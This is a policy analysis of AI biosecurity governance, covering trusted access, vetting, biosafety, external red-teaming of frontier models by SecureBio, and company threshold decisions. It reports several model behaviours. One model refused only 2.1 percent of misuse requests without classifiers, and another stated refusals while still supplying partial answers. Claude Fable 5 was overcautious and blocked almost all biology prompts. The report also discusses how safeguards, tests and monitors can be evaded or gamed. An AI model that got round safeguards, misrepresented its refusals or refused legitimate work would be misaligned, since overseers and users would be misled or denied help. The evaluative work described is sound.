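OpenAI also offers GPT-Rosalind to people working on defences against disease. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced sponsored access for developers of tools such as early-warning systems and disease models, and access for selected US and allied government bodies. OpenAI aims to help defenders at least as much as the same advances might help attackers.

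Applicants to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* describe the problem, the team, the budget and what success would look like. They also write three answers on responsible use, biosecurity and access controls, each of at most 2,500 characters. The three answers total about 1,200 words at most, which is enough to show whether an applicant has thought about misuse but not to show that its controls work. OpenAI also favours projects that share their results widely. This is sensible for a disease model, but some defensive research produces findings that would help an attacker, and for those projects a promise to share results widely should count against the applicant.

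Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the partners, combines AI, supercomputer simulations and laboratory tests to design possible medicines and vaccines against new threats. It is examining whether OpenAI's tools can help its scientists choose better candidates. Another partner, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, intends to add GPT-Rosalind to a system for screening mutant enzymes. A third, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is getting access to support its effort to speed up vaccine development. Separately, OpenAI and Los Alamos are exploring how AI can help design proteins and catalysts.

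None of these announcements includes a result. They describe the work with the verbs "examining", "intends" and "exploring", and the director of Livermore's Bioresilience Incubator said only that "these efforts may help" to strengthen the science behind biodefence. The lack of results does not mean that the partnerships have failed, because developing a vaccine candidate takes far longer than a few months. The Los Alamos pilot with beginners, which came from one of these partnerships, is finished, but it measured uplift rather than defence.

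OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* promises that such partnerships will eventually produce evidence about how AI can strengthen biological resilience, and says the work will inform safeguards and evaluations. To keep that promise, the partners would need to publish comparisons, such as how long it takes to find a promising vaccine candidate with and without the model, because a list of institutions with access only shows who has agreed to take part.

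### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The largest public commitment came on 24 October, when the British government announced an independent non-profit to develop AI for biological defence. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the lab's backing at up to £300 million. It will first aim to detect new threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

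Only £100 million of this is government funding. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind has not put a figure on its contribution. Its scientists will join research collaborations, and it "will look to provide" access to its models, which is not a firm commitment. Basecamp Research, a British company, will contribute its biology models and expertise.

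Credits are useful to an organisation that plans to run large models, but they cannot pay for virologists or laboratory equipment. They probably also cost the companies less than their face value, because the price of using a model is normally higher than the cost of running it. The lab's success may therefore depend more on the £100 million it can spend freely than on the £200 million in credits.

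The companies' contributions also tie the lab to their products. This would be a serious conflict of interest if the lab mainly judged the safety of those products. Its initial work is on detection and medicines, so the more likely problem is that its scientists will use a sponsor's model when a cheaper or more specialised tool would work better. Having several suppliers should reduce that risk.

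### Does vetting keep out the wrong people?

Neither company seems to have published how many organisations have applied, how many it has rejected or how often it has revoked access. Suppose 1,000 organisations apply, 10 of them are fronts for weapons work, and the vetting rejects 90 percent of the fronts and 10 percent of the genuine applicants. The vetting would stop 9 fronts, turn away 99 genuine organisations and give 1 front access. Whether this is a good result depends on what the remaining front could do with the model and how quickly monitoring would find it. The real rejection rates could be much better or worse.

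The same gap affects risk estimates. Anterola and colleagues would apply a lower factor to models for vetted users, but there are no public data for choosing that factor, so a company could pick one that puts its model comfortably below a limit.

Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure of five worrying cases is the best available evidence, although it concerns misuse of Claude in general and does not show that vetted access failed. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the people Anthropic blocked were scientists, so a check of scientific credentials alone might well have approved them. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed out that Anthropic had acted voluntarily, without legal guardrails.

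The cases show that monitoring can find suspicious research, but not how often it does, because nobody knows how many cases Anthropic missed. They also suggest that developers should ask what a project is for and who is paying for it, as well as who the scientists are.

Insiders are even harder to screen out. American investigators blamed the 2001 letter attacks on a senior biodefence researcher who did legitimate defensive research at a legitimate institution, and who would presumably have passed any check of his employer. OpenAI requires customers to have insider-risk controls for this reason. A developer could test its vetting process by having outsiders submit realistic but false applications, and could publish the share that succeeded without describing how.

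Universities and companies often have a biosafety committee that reviews a proposed experiment's materials, containment and staff training before it starts, which an AI company cannot easily do itself. The committee's records show what work a scientist has permission to do in the laboratory. Comparing them with the scientist's requests to the model, which the AI company can see, could reveal that someone approved to study a harmless bacterium has begun asking about a dangerous virus.

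But a biosafety committee reviews only the work that researchers tell it about. It may never see work done entirely on a computer, and it usually focuses much more on preventing accidents than on a scientist's motives. Committee review is therefore a poor replacement for vetting, though it is a useful addition.

### More biology, more accidents

Trusted access could increase the risk of accidents even if every user is honest. In GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, Sudarshan and Hersman argue that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate misuse and neglected biosafety, the prevention of accidents and other unintended harm. Laboratory accidents are well documented in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. AI will probably lead more people to do more ambitious experiments, which creates more opportunities for accidents.

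They worry particularly about a "gray zone" of hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but have little biosafety experience. Such newcomers could cause a disproportionate share of accidents. In an invented example, 1,000 established laboratories each have a 1 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, so they have about 10 accidents. If AI brings in 500 new laboratories with a 3 percent chance each, they will add about 15. A 50 percent increase in laboratories would then raise the yearly total from about 10 accidents to about 25.

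AI could also make each experiment safer by catching mistakes in a plan or letting robots handle the samples. If it halved both accident rates in the example, the total would be 12 or 13, still above the original 10. So the argument depends on whether AI increases the amount of risky work faster than it improves safety, and there are no good data on this yet. GovAI says only that the overall risk "may" rise.

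Sudarshan and Hersman propose four first steps:

1. Developers should require biosafety certification or assurances before giving anyone managed access to models with high-risk biological abilities.
2. A central registry should collect accidents and near misses in work that involves AI.
3. Insurers, grant-makers and investors should consider biosafety standards when they decide whom to support.
4. Self-driving laboratories, where AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out, should have containment standards and rules for when to stop for human review.

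OpenAI asks applicants about their governance but does not publish a biosafety standard that they must meet, so the certification requirement would strengthen its current process. But the requirement would miss much of the gray zone. A hobbyist who can't get GPT-Rosalind can use a public model or download one, and may then work with no oversight. Developers could reduce this problem by helping small laboratories meet the standard instead of rejecting them.

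Pressure from funders would reach more of these laboratories, because even a start-up that uses only public models needs money. The registry looks like the best place to begin, because it would make it possible to check whether AI is causing more accidents, and where, before governments impose expensive rules on everyone.

Rules for stopping an automated experiment also seem practical. In OpenAI's study with Ginkgo, a program rejected mixtures that the robots could not make. A similar check could pause an experiment when the AI proposes a material or procedure outside the laboratory's approved safety limits. Those limits would be hard to set, because an AI system may combine individually harmless steps in a way that nobody considered when writing the limits.

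## Testing and review by outside organisations

Developers let vetted biologists use less restricted models for research, and let a few outsiders use them to check how dangerous the models are. An outside organisation can supply a test for the developer to run, run its own tests on an unreleased model, or review the developer's evidence and reasoning. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, has done all three.

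Outside organisations have had the widest reach by supplying tests. Ho and Berg found that the virology test was among the three benchmarks developers used most in their 2025 system cards. But a developer that runs an outside test still chooses the version of the model, the tools and how much computing power to use, and decides which results to publish. Outsiders who test the model themselves make more of these choices, though they learn only how the model behaves. A reviewer can find out what the company left out and how it reached its conclusion, but has to trust that the company ran its tests properly.

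If a developer relies on SecureBio for all of this work and SecureBio misjudges which laboratory skills matter, the same mistake could distort the developer's scores, the outside test and the review.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its first findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

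The versions SecureBio received shared the same underlying model and differed in their safeguards:

- one with the biology classifiers off, which could still refuse requests because of its training, and which OpenAI later updated
- a railfree one, with neither classifiers nor trained refusals
- three with full production safeguards

OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but SecureBio chose the methods. It used question sets, long tasks for agents, a test of refusals, and conversations between its own virologists and the model.

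The most important finding was that the version with the classifiers off refused only 2.1 percent of requests in one test of misuse. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless and then kept helping. SecureBio thought that this could reduce the direct risk, but that the help might still apply to something harmful. After the interim report, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. In the versions with production safeguards, the classifiers had blocked every request throughout.

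Members of the public would probably have had to get past the classifiers to get this help. SecureBio still wanted the model to refuse on its own, because attackers may defeat the classifiers and developers may turn them off for trusted users. OpenAI, for example, does not run its real-time monitors for approved users of GPT-Rosalind.

The second safeguard, the model's own refusals, can greatly reduce how many dangerous requests succeed. Suppose the classifiers miss 5 percent of dangerous requests. If the model refuses 99 percent of those, only 0.05 percent of all dangerous requests succeed (0.05 × 0.01). If it refuses 2.1 percent of them, 4.9 percent of all dangerous requests succeed (0.05 × 0.979), about a hundred times as many. The 5 and 99 percent are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. In practice, a request that gets past one may be more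 likely to get past the other.

The episode is good evidence that outside testing can improve a model before release, although OpenAI's own tests might have caught the problem in the remaining two and a half weeks. SecureBio had two advantages that other testers may lack. It had given the same test to earlier models, so it could tell that the low refusal rate was new. It also had a version without classifiers. With only the production versions, it would have seen every test request refused and missed the weakness.

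SecureBio also helped by reporting the problem early. OpenAI produced the update within a week of the interim findings. If SecureBio had waited until its final report, OpenAI would have had four days to produce the update before the release.

The updated version's perfect score does not show that similar behaviour outside the test was also corrected, because the developer may have corrected only the behaviour that the test measures. SecureBio makes such a narrow fix harder by forbidding companies to train on its tests and giving them only summary scores. A different test of the same kind of misuse would be a better check.

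### How access changed during 2026

OpenAI gave SecureBio much less to work with in April than in November:

| Model | Access | Versions tested before release | Test of the release safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 to 9 April | Two, both with filters off | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Before the limited release of 26 June | Several with filters off, including a railfree one | After the limited release |
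| GPT-6.2 Astra | From 26 October | Filters off, railfree, and production safeguards | Before release |

Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience questioned GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours. Two of them could not assess its knowledge of their own fields because it kept refusing to answer. It also refused so many steps of a protein-design test that the remaining answers supported few conclusions. Testing a version without guardrails would have solved both problems.

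The GPT-5.5 report also shows why a refusal rate can overstate how well a model protects against misuse. The model sometimes declined a request and then supplied part of the answer. On one task it stated a refusal in every run, which would count as a perfect refusal rate, but it still earned points.

SecureBio did not systematically test how easily a determined user could get around the safeguards, so it was unsure how robust they were. It thought the model's general answers probably limited how much it could help novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from good high-level advice. It therefore considered help with sophisticated planning by experts a critical concern.

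SecureBio had access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, so its staff could judge the model's ability more directly. SecureBio reported "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", although people still had to make up for the model's limited judgement. This finding was based on the specialists' opinion, and there was no control group.

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations, so the results came too late to influence that first release. The model answered 99 percent of safe prompts but refused only 66 percent of high-risk ones, compared with more than 90 percent for the best models. These weaker refusals were less dangerous while only trusted organisations could use the model. Claude Fable 5 had the opposite problem at launch, when it blocked almost all biology prompts.

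The 66 percent and the 2.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra come from different tests, so they can't be compared or used to tell whether OpenAI's safeguards improved between June and November. SecureBio's access improved more clearly. By November, SecureBio could separately examine the model's ability, its trained refusals and the complete safeguards before its public release.

### Reviewing the company's reasoning

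Outsiders can't tell from testing the model whether the company drew the right conclusion from its own evidence. To check a decision like Anthropic's on CB-2, they would need to read the private plans, see how much the graders disagreed and ask what result would have led the company to decide differently.

SecureBio has written a report on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* cites SecureBio's report when describing how an assessor who had all the non-public data and answers to follow-up questions could publish conclusions about a model's risk. MCNAIR wants similar assessments for every major release, and criticised Anthropic for not disclosing any outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's biological and chemical risks.

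METR has done this kind of review for a different risk, that of AI automating research. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions about its February 2026 Risk Report. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence, so readers could see what they had to take on trust. METR judged that the Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR published both its original review and the updated one, with an appendix on the differences. A biology review could use the same method without publishing any dangerous details.

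Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets fairly strong rules for these reviews. Reviewers see the Risk Report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. They judge whether it contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether Anthropic was right to withhold what it did from the public. They may not reveal confidential matters such as a model's size or cost, but they can otherwise publish any criticism, including of how Anthropic treated them. The reviewing organisation must have no financial stake in Anthropic, and its income and reputation should not depend entirely on working with AI companies.

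The commitment to use outside reviewers is much weaker. Anthropic must commission a review only when a Risk Report both covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and omits important information from its public version. Anthropic's April 2026 revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. The Trust had not requested one as of mid-August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. GovAI considers the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's statements about itself.

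Timing weakens the reviews too. Outside reviewers receive a Risk Report after Anthropic's executives have approved it and within a week of the board receiving it. They then have 30 days to comment, so their findings will usually come too late to affect the decision, although they can influence the next one. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board's.

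### The AEF-1 standard

Outside testers need their own rules, because a company could otherwise choose a friendly tester and present the result as independent. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest.

To meet AEF-1, SecureBio asks for model versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and for versions without safeguards. It publishes which versions it had access to and for how long, and says so if its access was too limited to judge a risk. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and conclusions in its public reports.

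Some companies pay SecureBio to cover the cost of an assessment, and in other cases it accepts no money. It discloses which arrangement applies and never takes funding that depends on the results. This removes a direct financial incentive to reach a particular result, but a tester that depends on companies for access may still hesitate to criticise a company that could choose another tester next time.

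Developers see SecureBio's report before publication and can ask for confidential business information to be removed, but they can't have a result removed just because it makes the model look bad. SecureBio also withholds dangerous information and states whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. That statement is especially useful in biology, where readers often can't see the most important evidence.

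*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and, where feasible, publish enough for others to repeat the work. It is rarely sensible to let the public fully repeat tests of biological misuse, but a second vetted organisation could repeat them privately and publish whether it got the same result.

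SecureBio has also adopted rules to protect its tests. It keeps some tasks permanently private and compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the rest. A much lower score on the private tasks would suggest that a model had seen the others in training. SecureBio also puts distinctive text in its tests so that it can recognise leaked copies. It publishes corrections when it finds errors or changes its mind.

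AEF-1's main weakness is that it binds testers but not developers. If a company offers two days of access to a heavily restricted model, the tester can decline or report the problem, but the standard can't be used to force the company to offer more. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, also assesses its own compliance. Critics can check the self-assessment in its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, but an audit by another member of the forum would be stronger evidence.

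### Government testing

Governments can be more independent than testers who rely on companies for income, and they may have classified knowledge about weapons programmes. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reports that the American and British AI safety institutes were developing and running tests for biological risk by the end of 2024. In November and December that year, the two institutes published results from joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including tests on biology. Those models are now far out of date, so the tests are useful mainly as a precedent for governments testing models before release and publishing the results.

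Both countries also belong to a ten-member group whose other members include Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The group used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). It now focuses on the science of measuring what AI can do. UK AISI (2026), the British institute, announced that the group had completed its first guidance on best practice, which is meant to support outside evaluators. Shared methods would make it easier to compare one institute's results with another's, but the guidance does not give either institute a right to test a model.

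European officials are still working out who should qualify as an outside evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for July, on how independent and well qualified evaluators should be. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not explain what that means in practice.

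The American government has shown that it can act quickly against a released model, but it hasn't shown that it has a good process for deciding when to do so. After Claude Fable 5 came out in June, officials feared that users could get around its safeguards and use its hacking abilities. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals, and the company withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them. SecureBio expects that this kind of improvising would be even more dangerous in biology, where officials agree less about which abilities should alarm them.

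### Limited access and the reasons for it

A short test can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 200 conversations of a certain kind. Testers who hold 100 such conversations will see no dangerous answer about 61 percent of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰). With 600 conversations, they will see none about 5 percent of the time. Automated tests can easily run that many conversations, but long conversations with experts take time, and few fit into 22 hours.

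Freedom to choose methods also helps outside testers less if the developer controls everything else. SecureBio complains that access varies between companies and that companies often define the scope of the testing. SecureBio chose its own methods for testing GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI controlled which versions SecureBio received and when.

Developers also don't have to act on what outside testers find. OpenAI fixed the weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, but it could have released the model unchanged. SecureBio could then have published the problem, and bad publicity harms a company. But SecureBio's public summary came out 15 days after the release. The threat of publicity is also weaker when a finding is too dangerous to describe.

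Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. A railfree model may give harmful answers to anyone who can reach it, so every additional tester increases the risk of misuse or a leak. According to The Next Web's article on Anthropic's contractors, the company acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of its suppliers, for example as a red-teamer. Anthropic's review of the contractors' conversations found no clearly concerning misuse.

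The contractor case is a strong argument for vetting testers carefully, but not for limiting vetted testers to a week. Testers can use a model on the developer's servers without receiving its weights, and the developer can limit access to named people and record what they do. Recording lets the developer see the testers' questions, so they also need an agreement like SecureBio's ban on training.

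The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, accepts that outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, make its methods more independent and add expertise. It recommends them only "where appropriate", to complement the company's own assessments of abilities and safeguards. This flexibility is reasonable for a minor update that adds little ability, but much less so for a new flagship model, where a company could use the phrase to avoid an inconvenient test.

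Lack of money also limits outside testing. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Testers paid from this fund would depend less on pleasing any one developer. But if the companies also controlled the fund, they could still favour testers who were lenient with all of them. An independent board that assigned testers to models would remove much of the pressure to be lenient.

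### SecureBio's proposals

SecureBio wants the US government to require an independent biological evaluation of every model the government buys or uses. It also proposes some protection from lawsuits for developers that submit their models and deal with the risks found. These measures would reward testing without requiring it for every model, but they would have less influence over a company that doesn't sell to the government or worry much about being sued.

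The legal protection could also give developers a reason to seek the easiest test available, if a brief test of a restricted version were enough to qualify. Lawmakers could prevent this by protecting only developers that gave testers enough time, the freedom to publish and a version of the model without guardrails. They would also have to define what counts as dealing with a risk, since a developer might make a narrow fix that passes the test without dealing with the wider risk.

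The second proposal is to standardise the tests so that different models' scores can be compared. SecureBio already combines several of its benchmarks in a Bio Capabilities Index, and scores on the index have risen with successive generations of models. Such an index can help spot a sudden jump, but it has the same limits as the benchmarks it combines. SecureBio sells or supplies some of the services that its proposals would promote, so governments should involve other organisations in choosing the standard.

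A 2026 Virginia law directed a state commission to study a milder approach, in which developers would voluntarily submit their models to expert bodies and receive a seal of approval if they met safety benchmarks. The seal would help buyers identify careful companies, but it would do little about developers that didn't apply because they expected to fail.

SecureBio also proposes a national rule that would keep advanced biological abilities away from unverified users by default. This would turn the companies' separate trusted-access programmes into a common system. The rule would be hard to apply to models whose weights anyone can download, and its effect on researchers would depend on how quickly and fairly they could get verified.

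SecureBio acknowledges that policymakers would still have to decide who can declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what must happen next. Without waiting for those decisions or a new law, developers could make outside testing more useful by publishing which findings they acted on, what they changed and why they rejected any other recommendations.

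## How companies judge their own results, and where that can fail

A few people inside the company decide which thresholds a model has crossed, based on test scores, expert ratings and outside reports. This evidence is usually mixed. Four decisions show how Anthropic and OpenAI have dealt with it.

| Model | Date | Decision | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards, as a precaution | A planning trial with a result just under the company's limit |
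| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High, as a precaution | Small gains on models that were already close to High |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | CB-1 but not CB-2 | Experts who found its judgement and its ideas weak |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High but not Critical | Little progress on the tests for Critical, and two experts who found its ideas weak |

In 2025 both companies added safeguards because they could not rule out a danger. In 2026 each kept a model below the next threshold because it thought the model was not capable enough to reach it. The 2026 decisions are much harder to support, because the companies have to show that a model can't do something.

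### Safeguards adopted out of doubt

None of Anthropic's tests showed that Claude Opus 4 could help a beginner through every step of making a weapon, but the planning trial's result was too close to the company's limit for acceptable risk. Ho and Berg quote the company as saying it was taking a "precautionary and provisional action" because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later over ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and work through long tasks. The company rated the model High even though, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

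The results could have supported either decision. On questions about hard-to-find know-how, the model scored above 63 percent, the 80th-percentile expert's score, but not above 80 percent, the score of the experts' consensus answers. On the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, it did better than any earlier OpenAI model but worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates, which was 42 percent. OpenAI had earlier reported a score of 43 percent for its o3 model on that test, just above the median scientist, but the figure fell when the company corrected further for answers that o3 could have found online. Whether a model outperformed experts therefore depended on which expert baseline OpenAI used and how thoroughly it corrected for answers available online.

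Seven specialists then spent three to five hours each with a version without safety guardrails. They put its success rate on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, and thought it could greatly help graduate students who had laboratory experience. They also found wrong details that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. A separate group of experts, from the company Signature Science, found no significant help with designing novel threats beyond what existing resources offered.

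SecureBio asked the model ten very hard questions that mostly required a thorough search of the literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. That comparison overstates the newer model's advantage, because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. Another model with the same overall ability as o3 would probably also have scored higher than o3 on these questions.

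OpenAI chose High because earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each recent gain might look minor, but several together could push a model over it. This reasoning was sound and avoids the mistake of comparing each model only with the one before it.

### Why the next threshold needs stronger evidence

Both 2025 decisions make sense without proof of danger because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let q be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, C the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and L the harm that safeguards would prevent if the model does have the ability. Adding them is worthwhile when

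q × L > C, or q > C / L

If the harm would be 100 times the cost of safeguards, a company should add them if q, the probability that the model is dangerous, exceeds 1 percent.

The same formula makes it hard to justify staying below the next threshold, because the company then has to get q under C / L. One clear success on a realistic task can show that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools.

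Suppose a company starts with a 10 percent estimate that a model has the dangerous ability. It runs a test that a harmless model would always fail and that a dangerous one would fail 20 percent of the time because of weak elicitation. If the model fails, the estimate drops to about 2.2 percent. If it fails another test with a separate 20 percent chance of missing the ability, the estimate drops to 0.4 percent, which is low enough. But if the same weakness in elicitation affects both tests, the estimate stays at 2.2 percent. Ten failed tests that share one flaw would be no more reassuring than one. (These numbers are invented.)

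Companies have found it fairly easy to stay below the upper thresholds. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives one reason. The CB-2 and Critical thresholds each describe an endpoint, so evidence that a model lacks any piece of it counts towards "not crossed". A company that tests enough steps will almost always find one that the model does badly.

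Mythos Preview, the earlier model, lacked judgement. According to the summary *CB Threat Models*, it made plans too complicated, ranked feasible and infeasible ideas poorly and did badly at work that needed a genuinely new approach. Anthropic's case is strongest where it rests on the last of these weaknesses. CB-2 concerns a well-funded team of recent PhDs, who could probably simplify an overcomplicated plan themselves but would have much more trouble supplying an original idea that only a few hundred people in the world could have had.

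Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 for similar reasons. According to MCNAIR, the main reasons were that the model lacked strategic judgement, failed to come up with expert-level ideas and gave poorly calibrated technical advice.

Some of OpenAI's evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is below Critical is weaker. The simulated laboratory project comes closest to the work that Critical describes, but it still has no threshold for concern. The most direct evidence that the model lacks the ability is the verdict, quoted by Turner, from the closed pilot in which the two experts imitated a novice.

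OpenAI has treated its top threshold for cyberattacks differently from its top threshold for biology. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It then strengthened its safeguards and rated the model Critical. A company can therefore treat a model as having reached an upper threshold, as well as a lower one, when it cannot rule that out. If OpenAI had applied this standard to GPT-6.2 Astra in biology, the published evidence would probably not have been enough to rule out Critical ability confidently. The difference may be partly due to measurement, since SecureBio considers biological ability harder to observe and measure than hacking ability.

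A mistake in the biology rating is also less serious because GPT-6.2 Astra is rated Critical for cyberattacks, so OpenAI already has to protect it during development. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, those protections included encrypting saved copies of the model, restricting access to them and monitoring internal use. These measures make theft harder whatever the thief's purpose. Mowshowitz writes that he would worry more about the biology rating if the model were not already Critical in cyber. A future model could be exceptional at biology but ordinary at hacking. Its cyber rating would not trigger these protections, so its biology rating would matter a lot.

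The LessWrong essay proposes intermediate warning levels, tied to measurable results on separate steps of the process. When a model reached one, the company would have to explain why it was not adding protection. This would reverse the burden of proof, which better fits the consequences of a mistake. However, ordinary progress would regularly set off warnings, and companies would learn to explain them away unless each required only a modest response, such as closer monitoring. The list of steps would also have to stay private, because it would show an attacker where the difficulties are.

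### The MCNAIR review of Mythos 5.1

MCNAIR's reviewers examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agreed with Anthropic that the model probably does not meet CB-2. But they objected to how Anthropic reached that conclusion, and expected the same level of testing to be inadequate for more powerful models.

Their main complaint was that the decision depended too heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic's rule for Mythos Preview had counted top uplift ratings from a third of the experts, and at least three of them, as a sign of CB-2. None of the three chemists gave Mythos 5.1 that rating. But if a third of all qualified chemists would have given it, a panel of three would still include none of them 30 percent of the time (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔), compared with 2.6 percent for a panel of nine.

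Nine experts can be enough to reject a strong claim when they all agree, but three are too few even then. With three chemists, the requirement for at least three top ratings would also have meant that all three had to give the model the highest score. But a larger panel would not correct a mistake that all the experts share, such as underrating a kind of help that none of them has needed.

MCNAIR also found no sign that Anthropic had introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May 2026. Expert exercises take a lot of time, and the reviewers worry that these exercises will become impractical as models improve faster. The reviewers want Anthropic and outside groups to build automated tests of the steps most likely to hold an attacker back.

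Their third objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. The company had given outsiders a near-final version to assess several other risks, including models acting on their own, so it evidently could arrange such access. That makes the omission harder to explain. An outside group might still have seen the biology evidence without Anthropic announcing it, but the public can't give the company credit for an undisclosed check.

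### Did Mythos 5.1 get enough computing power?

The reviewers suspected that one automated test, in which the model analyses and designs RNA sequences, did not bring out the model's full ability. Anthropic told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours. The model had up to two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate.

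MCNAIR compared the two budgets in money. One million tokens cost $50 at the price of Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model. The reviewers put the pay of comparable research scientists at about $150 to $250 an hour, so the human effort was worth:

- at the low end, 2 hours × $150 = $300, or 6 times the model's tokens
- at the high end, 3 hours × $250 = $750, or 15 times the model's tokens

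MCNAIR estimated that people received 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model, a range that overlaps with this one but is lower. The reviewers did not show their calculation. They may have added the cost of the processor and tools to the model's side. If that raised the model's total to between $75 and $150, the ratio would run from $300 / $150 = 2 to $750 / $75 = 10, which matches their estimate. They may also have allowed for people who finished early, since three hours was a maximum. Under any of these assumptions, people had the larger budget.

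Money is only a rough way to compare a model's token budget with a specialist's time, because nobody knows how many tokens are worth an hour of that time. It would be more useful to know whether the model's score was still rising when it reached its token limit. For example, if it scored 30 percent with 250,000 tokens, 38 percent with 500,000 and 45 percent with one million, Anthropic stopped too early. If it scored 44, 45 and 45 percent, a bigger budget would have changed little. MCNAIR asked Anthropic to publish such figures, raise the budget or explain why one million tokens was enough.

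The token budget matters even more for CB-2 than the comparison with people suggests. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars. At $50 per million tokens, 1 percent of a $1 million budget would buy 200 million tokens, 200 times what the model got in the test. Much of that would probably be wasted, because a model that is stuck often stays stuck. But the team could also make many separate attempts, and it would need only one good design. OpenAI acknowledged this general problem in 2025 by describing its results as a lower bound that more prompting, further training or longer runs might exceed.

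### Commercial incentives

Anthropic and OpenAI both earn money from the models they judge. When Anthropic disclosed misuse of Claude in September 2026, it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, according to the news outlet WDBO. Two days before the disclosure, one of its researchers announced his resignation over concerns that the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly.

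An incentive can affect a result even if nobody falsifies it, because testing involves many choices that reasonable people could make either way, such as whom to recruit, how much computing power to allow and which baseline to use. If the true uplift ratio is 3.4 and each of five such choices lowers the measured figure by 10 percent, the company will report 3.4 × 0.9⁵, or about 2.0. That is about 40 percent too low, even though every choice could be defensible.

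The incentive is stronger at some thresholds than at others. Another model rated CB-1 or High now adds relatively little burden for its developer, because the classifiers already exist. A Critical rating would require protection during development, and OpenAI might have to slow its research to provide it. If an Anthropic model crossed CB-2, the commitments triggered would be fairly modest, so the harm would be mostly to the company's reputation, which presumably matters more than usual shortly before a share sale.

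Anthropic answers that it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". It can also point to decisions that went against its interests. It added safeguards to Opus 4 on uncertain evidence, and it released Fable 5 with biology almost entirely blocked, which annoyed paying customers. The Next Web reported that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

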